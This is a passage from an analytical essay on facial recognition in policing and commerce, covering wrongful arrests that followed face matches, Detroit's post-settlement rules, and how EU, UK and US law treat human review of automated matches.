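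A line-up is meant to test a suspicion that came from somewhere else. If police suspect a man because he owns the getaway car, there is no particular reason for an innocent owner to look like the robber, so a witness who picks him adds real evidence. But face recognition software selects people because they look like the culprit, so the witness sees one lookalike among several people who resemble the culprit less.

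Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60 per cent of the time, an innocent suspect of ordinary appearance 10 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6 for the ordinary suspect but by only 1.5 for the lookalike. If each suspect started with an even chance of being guilty, picks by two independent witnesses would raise that chance to 97 per cent for the ordinary suspect and 69 per cent for the lookalike. Even 69 per cent is too high if the same resemblance could have misled both witnesses, because their mistakes wouldn't be independent. A third identification, in court, by a witness who has already seen the suspect's photograph adds even less.

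Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups that followed a facial recognition match. Williams's line-up was especially poor because the guard who viewed it hadn't seen the thief and could do little more than compare pictures, as the software had already done. Detectives who compare the pictures themselves are also repeating the software's work, and experiments on automation bias suggest that knowing about the match makes them more likely to agree with it.

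The sheriff's office called Richardson's 85 per cent a "probability rating", but it was a similarity score, not a probability. Robert Dillon, whom police in Jacksonville Beach accused of trying to lure a child, was also misidentified, with a 93 per cent match. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says he lived more than 300 miles away and had never been there, and that the false match tainted the photo array in his case as well.

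### The right face and the wrong man

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another Jacksonville arrest. An undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl received two photographs from a man on a dating app. The sheriff's office ran them through facial recognition and arrested a 38-year-old father. Biometric Update explains in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that the sender had copied the photographs from the father's Facebook page. Better software wouldn't have prevented the arrest, because the photographs did show the father. After he was released on bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

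The software had identified the face in the pictures, but police needed to know who had sent them. Only other evidence, such as records of who used the account, could establish that. The same problem arises in Lipps's case, because the photograph on a fake identity card need not show the person carrying it, so even a perfect match to the card would not have established who was at the bank counter.

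### Ordinary bad policing?

Police and some outside experts argue that these are failures of investigation rather than of technology. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database that Jacksonville searched for the father's photographs, calls them "a people problem". Manjeet Rege, who directs an AI centre in Minnesota, says much the same about Fargo in the University of St. Thomas' *In the News*. Witnesses misidentified people long before facial recognition existed, and in each of the five cases a few phone calls might have cleared the suspect.

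Any competent detective should have caught the mistakes listed by Yu and Wessler, who blame the technology. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though the carjacker on the footage wasn't pregnant. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

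Facial recognition software changed who could become a suspect. A tip or a number plate usually leads to a person with some connection to the crime, whereas a face search may return someone whose only connection is a resemblance. The Florida database holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs. With that many faces, a convincing lookalike may well live hundreds of miles away. There is no sign that police would have heard of Lipps, Richardson or Choudhury without the search, so each arrest depended on both the match and the failure to check it.

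Distance should also have made detectives more cautious. Few people travel from Tennessee to North Dakota to rob a bank with a fake card, so a match to someone in Tennessee with no known link to Fargo has a low prior probability of being correct and needs more evidence than usual. Instead, police seem to have let the match determine what they looked for. They looked for likeness, though in all five cases there was evidence that the person had been somewhere else. Lipps's lawyers said her bank records appeared to be "readily available".

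Judges can't catch the problem if they don't know how police found the suspect. In Osorio's case, a Kentucky detective wrote that he had found a mugshot "using investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. A grand jury indicted Osorio before he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and saw "good reason" to think a fuller account would have prevented the warrant. The ruling came before any trial, so the detective, who denies wrongdoing, may still win.

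None of this shows whether face matches result in wrongful arrests more often than other leads do. To find out, a researcher could take random samples of arrests that began with a match and arrests that began with a tip, then compare how often police arrested the wrong person in each.

### The successes police cite

Police can cite many more successes than there are known mistakes. Besides New York's 2,878 arrests, the Federation of American Scientists mentions almost 3,000 missing children whom police in New Delhi identified with face recognition. It also cites 68 trafficking suspects whom the FBI and a US child-protection charity identified or arrested in 2023, but doesn't say how many of those cases depended on the technology.

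These figures have the same weaknesses as the list of wrongful arrests. An arrest count doesn't show how many of the people arrested were guilty, or how many of them the police would have caught anyway. A count of arrests following a match would have included Lipps as a success on the day marshals arrested her. The figure for missing children is more persuasive in principle, because relatives or records can confirm a child's identity, but it doesn't show how many identifications were confirmed.

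Dismissing all of these cases would still be unreasonable. A search can produce a name when police have no other lead, and if DNA or phone records then tie that person to the crime, the match was useful without serving as evidence. Police could make a much stronger argument by publishing how many searches they ran, how many arrests followed, and how many of those arrests rested on other evidence and ended in a conviction.

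### Detroit's rules between the match and the warrant

Robert Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new police rules, which appear in full with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). They target the step at which a possible match becomes grounds for an arrest:

- **Before a photo line-up**, a supervisor must ensure that reliable evidence independent of the match points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the line-up can't include a picture that came from the face search.
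- **During the line-up**, an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is shows the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.
- **Before an arrest or a warrant request**, police need further independent evidence. A match plus a line-up identification isn't enough, and two commanding officers must approve in writing.
- **With any warrant request**, police must attach a report on the search that gives the original image, any changes made to it and anything that makes the result less reliable.

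The report must also state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the search returned only one, the absence of the other five is a reason to doubt the match. The form has no space for the similarity score or the candidate's rank, which a defence lawyer might also want to know.

Detroit's current rules would have blocked Williams's arrest at several points. They allow searches only for violent crimes and serious home invasions, so a stolen watch wouldn't qualify. A guard who hadn't seen the thief also couldn't be asked to pick him out of a line-up. In a case like Richardson's, where the two witnesses had met the seller, police would need independent evidence before showing them the suspect's picture. This is probably the most important rule, because replacing the photograph that the search returned with another picture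 of the same lookalike wouldn't make the line-up much fairer.

The rules are weaker where "independent" is open to interpretation. They list eyewitness testimony as acceptable evidence, and the approval form has a box for "witness statements". A statement that the robber was a young man with curly hair could meet this requirement even though it fits thousands of people. Eurasia Review proposes a better test, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and ask what reliable evidence still connects this person to the crime.

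There is some evidence that looser rules don't work. Detroit already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, with three independent sign-offs. Metro Times reports that two of the city's three known wrongful arrests happened under this policy, but the dates support this only for Woodruff's arrest in February 2023. Police arrested the other person, Michael Oliver, in July 2019, before they arrested Williams and wrote the policy. Woodruff's case still shows that several reviewers can all approve the same false match. The police department in Osorio's case also had a leads-only policy.

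The evidence that the new rules work is much weaker. The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, but the city had only three known cases in the five years before the settlement. At that rate, we would expect about one in the 22 months between the settlement and the list, and there would be a one in three chance of seeing none even if the rules had no effect. A recent case might also not have become public yet.

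The settlement requires Detroit police to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023, record what independent evidence supported each one, and notify prosecutors of any that had none. The audit is better evidence than lawsuits because it doesn't depend on anyone suing. It covers only the period before the new rules, so the department would have to repeat it for arrests made since June 2024 to measure the rules' effect.

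## What the law requires of the human in the decision

Detroit's rules came from one man's lawsuit against the city and bind only its police force. Laws in Europe and some American states apply more widely, and they also say when a person must check a match before anyone acts on it. These laws differ in how good the check has to be and in what the person affected can find out afterwards.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

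Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

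A face template that identifies one person is special category data, which gets extra legal protection. An automated decision can use it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is valid only if the person has a real choice. *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a gym that lets members in only by facial recognition. The members' consent isn't valid, but it could be if the gym also accepted membership cards.

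An organisation can avoid these restrictions by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in closing several drivers' accounts. Those closures concerned alleged fraud rather than face checks, but the ruling shows that a company's claim of human review, like the one Uber made about Manjang, doesn't by itself prove that the review was meaningful.

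The GDPR doesn't cover police investigations. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police, and it lets national law authorise automated decisions if there are safeguards.

### When the score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

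The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it has already made an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

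How far this reasoning extends to faces is an open question. The table gives arguments on each side, not settled law.

| Who supplies the score and who acts on it | Why SCHUFA might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor reports that a selfie doesn't match, and a bank refuses the account | the bank turns away nearly everyone who fails | a quick video call may let the applicant through |
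| A watchlist company sends an alert, and a shop asks a customer to leave | staff may act on nearly every alert | staff compare the faces first, and losing access to one shop may not be serious enough |
| A vendor scores personality from a video, and an employer rejects low scorers | the score claims to predict behaviour, as a credit score does | the employer may give the score little weight |
| Software returns a suspect, and police arrest him | the search may have led police to him | police fall under different rules, and detectives should have other evidence |

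The personality score is the closest parallel. A face match identifies a person, whereas a credit score predicts what she will do. This difference probably doesn't exclude face matches from Article 22, which covers automated processing "including profiling" and so implies that other kinds count too. A bigger obstacle is that the customer must show a significant effect. Losing a courier account plainly qualifies, unlike having to use the other door at a gym.

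It is also hard to tell from records whether a reviewer "draws strongly" on a face score. In London, 99.5 per cent of alerts were right, so a reviewer who accepted every alert without looking would agree with the system about as often as one who made no mistakes. A court would learn more from how the reviewer handled the ten false alerts than from the overall rate of agreement.

### The explanation a refused person can demand

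In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied even suggested her credit was good.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to get her result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that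 she could check the firm's account.

For a credit score, a useful explanation might be "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years". A neural network that compares faces doesn't allow this kind of explanation, because nobody can tell an applicant which numbers in her template to change. The operator could still tell her which two pictures it compared, how they scored, where the threshold was and whether either picture was poor. From a short explanation such as "Your selfie scored 0.58, the threshold is 0.64, and your licence photograph is nine years old", she would know to send a newer photograph.

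Vendors reasonably object to giving exact scores, because an impostor could alter a fake picture little by little and watch the score rise. Saying that the match failed because the photograph was old would reveal less. The operator could disclose the exact figures later, after the applicant contests the refusal.

A false alert in a shop raises a different problem, because the watchlist picture shows somebody else. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must tell a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The same procedure covers other people's personal data. So a regulator could compare the two faces and tell the customer whether the software had made a mistake, without showing them the other person's picture.

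### Britain's looser rule, and why faces mostly fall outside it

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now take significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them object, get human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

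The old restrictions largely survive for special category data, so an automated decision based on a face match still needs explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. The restrictions may not apply to software that only estimates age or personality from a face, because it doesn't use the face to identify the person. If so, British law is stricter about matching faces, which software does well, than about inferring personality from them, which has hardly any evidence behind it.

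Similar provisions cover the police. Officers can delay telling the person about an automated decision for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful.

The ICO guidance notes that the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but its own passage on automated decisions still describes the old Article 22. It says human input must be "active" and meaningfully influence the outcome. How much input is necessary depends on the harm. At a concert, one of the staff should scrutinise the match before they stop someone. At the door to a secure building, a person may only need to check that the system works or give a second opinion. Operators should also be able to tell false matches from true ones and correct error rates that are too high. These requirements are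 sensible, but the guidance sets no minimum for the reviewer's accuracy, so an operator could comply with an attentive reviewer who is bad at matching faces.

### Two checkers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Police may do this live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. They also need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

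Other remote identification counts as high-risk. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. The design must also help reviewers understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias.

Requiring two people to agree screens out more false matches but also rejects more true ones. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted 21 per cent of the most convincing false matches and 67 per cent of the hardest true ones. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes and both had to agree to a match, they would accept about 4 per cent of the false matches but only 45 per cent of the true ones. In practice their mistakes would often coincide, so the second check would remove fewer false matches than that. The Act requires separate verification, but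 it doesn't clearly prevent the second reviewer from knowing what the first decided.

EU or national law can set aside the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A shop that may lawfully use a watchlist would therefore need two people to check the match before asking someone to leave, while police might need only one before detaining the same person. Urgency could justify this difference when police are looking for an armed suspect in a crowd, but it is a poor reason when a detective is searching with an old CCTV still and has no pressing deadline.

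Police have a further restriction with no such exception. They can't base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a remote identification system, whether the search is live or retrospective. An arrest on the match alone would break this rule, but one like Richardson's might not, because two witnesses had also picked him from line-ups.

One-to-one verification is outside the high-risk biometric category if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This exemption makes sense for unlocking a phone, but much less sense for a check that can end a courier's income. A system meant to decide on dismissals could still be high-risk under the employment heading of the EU AI Act. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Although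 a boarding gate searches many faces, it is probably outside the category of remote biometric identification because the passenger deliberately looks at the camera.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, points out that the Act allows the technology elsewhere, including in policing, but classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines apply the workplace ban to job applicants. But a personality trait such as conscientiousness isn't an emotion, so an employer could argue that scoring it from a photograph falls under the high-risk rules for hiring, not the ban.

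The bans, and the rule against acting solely on a live match, have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including remote identification and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require anyone to have two people check a match.

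### From Ed Bridges to Shaun Thompson

British courts have mostly considered whether police may scan a crowd, rather than how officers should check an alert. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras probably scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's policy gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate.

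The court also found that the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had argued partly that an officer checks each match. The judges didn't accept this, because people make mistakes too, particularly about identity. This is the clearest British ruling that a human check doesn't excuse a public body from testing its software.

The next big challenge, *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), failed in the High Court. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge had matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the court's official summary, officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the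 force's policy still let officers put cameras almost anywhere in London.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The policy allows live recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It has rules for watchlists and requires senior authorisation and an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate. The judges called this "a far cry" from relying on an officer's hunch. They held that the policy could refer to "operational experience" because that meant the force's collective evidence rather than one officer's instincts.

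The court considered only a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke equality law, and they accepted that police have the power to use the technology. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One is what an officer has to do after an alert. Comparing faces won't rule out a lookalike such as a brother, so the useful safeguard would have been a quick way for Thompson to prove his identity. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the claimants were set to appeal.

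### A British law in outline

No statute specifically governs police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. On 4 November 2026 the government said it would introduce one, after a consultation that closed in February. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to oversee them. Including other public bodies answers one complaint by William Webster, the biometrics commissioner. According to The Stack, he said in his response to the consultation that it was "silent" on uses outside policing.

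Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police could deploy it only where they believe wanted people could be present, and would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The plan also includes statutory codes for police and for businesses. It would become law through a Police Reform Bill, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

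The wording matters because wanted people "could be present" in almost any busy street. A duty to test for bias would achieve little unless the test used the threshold the force uses and a watchlist as long as its own, because the laboratory results for Corsight's software depended on both. The announcement describes a new algorithm for retrospective searches as "without bias", although the same kind of laboratory test found differences between groups at thresholds outside a certain range.

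Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached", and wants police to stop expanding their use of the technology until the safeguards exist. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory* reports that the institute, which studies technology and society, wants the code for businesses to be mandatory. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that Webster welcomed the plan but asked what would go into the Act and what into a code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

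Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, argues against bans and moratoria because they would stop police from gathering the evidence needed to regulate well. He would leave the detail to codes and regulations, which are easier to update, but he also wants independent authorisation for some deployments and one place where people can complain and get redress. The complaints route would help someone in Thompson's position more than another rule about where police can deploy the van.

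### American rules on arrest and consent

The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, but several states restrict what police can do with a match. Under Washington's 2020 law, a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. If an agency uses the technology for decisions that seriously affect people, such as decisions about housing or jobs, the law also requires review by a trained person with the authority to change those decisions. Colorado has a similar law.

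Maryland's rule, in force since October 2024, is stricter about evidence. A match can support probable cause only together with "additional, independently obtained evidence". A line-up built around a lookalike found by the software satisfies a sole-basis rule, but a defence lawyer in Maryland could argue that it isn't independent. A stranger on an email list ran the search in the case of Kimberlee Williams, who was arrested in Maryland three years before the rule took effect, so it is less clear that the rule would have helped her.

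Virginia forbids police to cite a match in a warrant application. This keeps a judge from giving the match too much weight, but it also keeps the judge from learning that police first suspected the person because of a resemblance, as in Osorio's case. Disclosing the match and requiring other evidence, as Detroit does, seems better.

In Illinois, a private company must get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 if it doesn't. Texas also requires consent, but only its attorney general can sue. These consent laws can stop a shop from scanning customers, but they don't require a shop that has consent to check its matches. Americans therefore depend mostly on cases like the one against Rite Aid for protection from inaccurate matches.

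### Competence, presence and the five jobs

The next table shows what some of these rules require for each of a reviewer's five possible jobs.

| Rule | Errors | Outside facts | Reasons | Exceptions | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after a permitted automated decision | if the person contests it | if the person supplies them | yes | possible | the organisation |
| AI Act, two-person check | yes | not required | not required | not required | the log names the reviewers |
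| AI Act, ban on match-only police decisions | not required | something besides the match | not required | not required | not specified |
| Washington, human review | trained reviewer | not required | not required | reviewer can change the decision | not specified |
| Maryland, independent evidence | not required | yes | disclosure to the defence | not required | not specified |

Of the rules in the table, the AI Act's two-person rule and Washington's human review most clearly require a competent check. But even these treat training as a sign of competence, and passport officers did no better than untrained people at matching faces. None of the rules in the table requires reviewers to reach a minimum score on a test with known false matches.

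A ban on acting "solely" on a match requires the least. Police can satisfy it with any second piece of evidence, however weak, and an organisation may try to satisfy the similar words in Article 22 by having someone click a button. A court can rule that a click isn't enough, as the one in Amsterdam did, but only after somebody has lost an account and found the money to sue. Maryland's rule doesn't cover the reviewer's skill, but it may still prevent more wrongful arrests than a second reviewer would, because in all five arrests described earlier, evidence of where the person had been contradicted the match.

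### Who can get the score, the threshold and the log

A person in the EU can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about her, and the CJEU has confirmed that this includes data the organisation generated itself. That should normally cover her similarity score. The threshold isn't data about her, so to learn it she would need the right to an explanation, which the GDPR guarantees only for automated decisions. If a reviewer took a meaningful part in the decision, that right may not apply. An organisation with an attentive reviewer can therefore have to tell her less than one with no reviewer.

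Under the AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made it. The Act also requires remote identification systems to log the database searched, the image that produced the match and who verified it. Users of the system must normally keep these logs for at least six months. The Act's minimum list of what to log doesn't include the score or threshold. The logs are for the operator and the authorities, so the person who was matched has no direct right to see them.

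In the United States, people have the best chance of learning how police used facial recognition on them if they are charged with a crime. Maryland's prosecutors must tell the defence which system and databases police used and hand over the results that led to further investigation. Washington State also requires disclosure before trial. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant, Francisco Arteaga, information about the software that had picked him out, including its error rates. Someone whom police question and release without charge has no trial in which to request this information, and may not know that there was a match.
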